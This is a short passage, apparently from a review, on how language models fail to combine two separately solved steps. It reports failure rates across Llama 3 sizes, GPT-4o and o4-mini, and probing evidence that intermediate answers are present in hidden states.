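The old benchmarks are no longer a good guide to what large models can do. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that, as early as 2020, ordinary pretraining had matched or beaten architectures designed for SCAN. They measured a more recent kind of failure, in which a model gets both steps of a task right separately but fails to combine them. On four of their tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can reason in writing before it answers. Stronger models have appeared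 since. Part of the difficulty came from inferring the task from examples, as the failure rate fell faster with model size when the prompt described the task.

In several tasks, Llama 3 3B's hidden states clearly contained the intermediate answer even in examples where the model got the final answer wrong.
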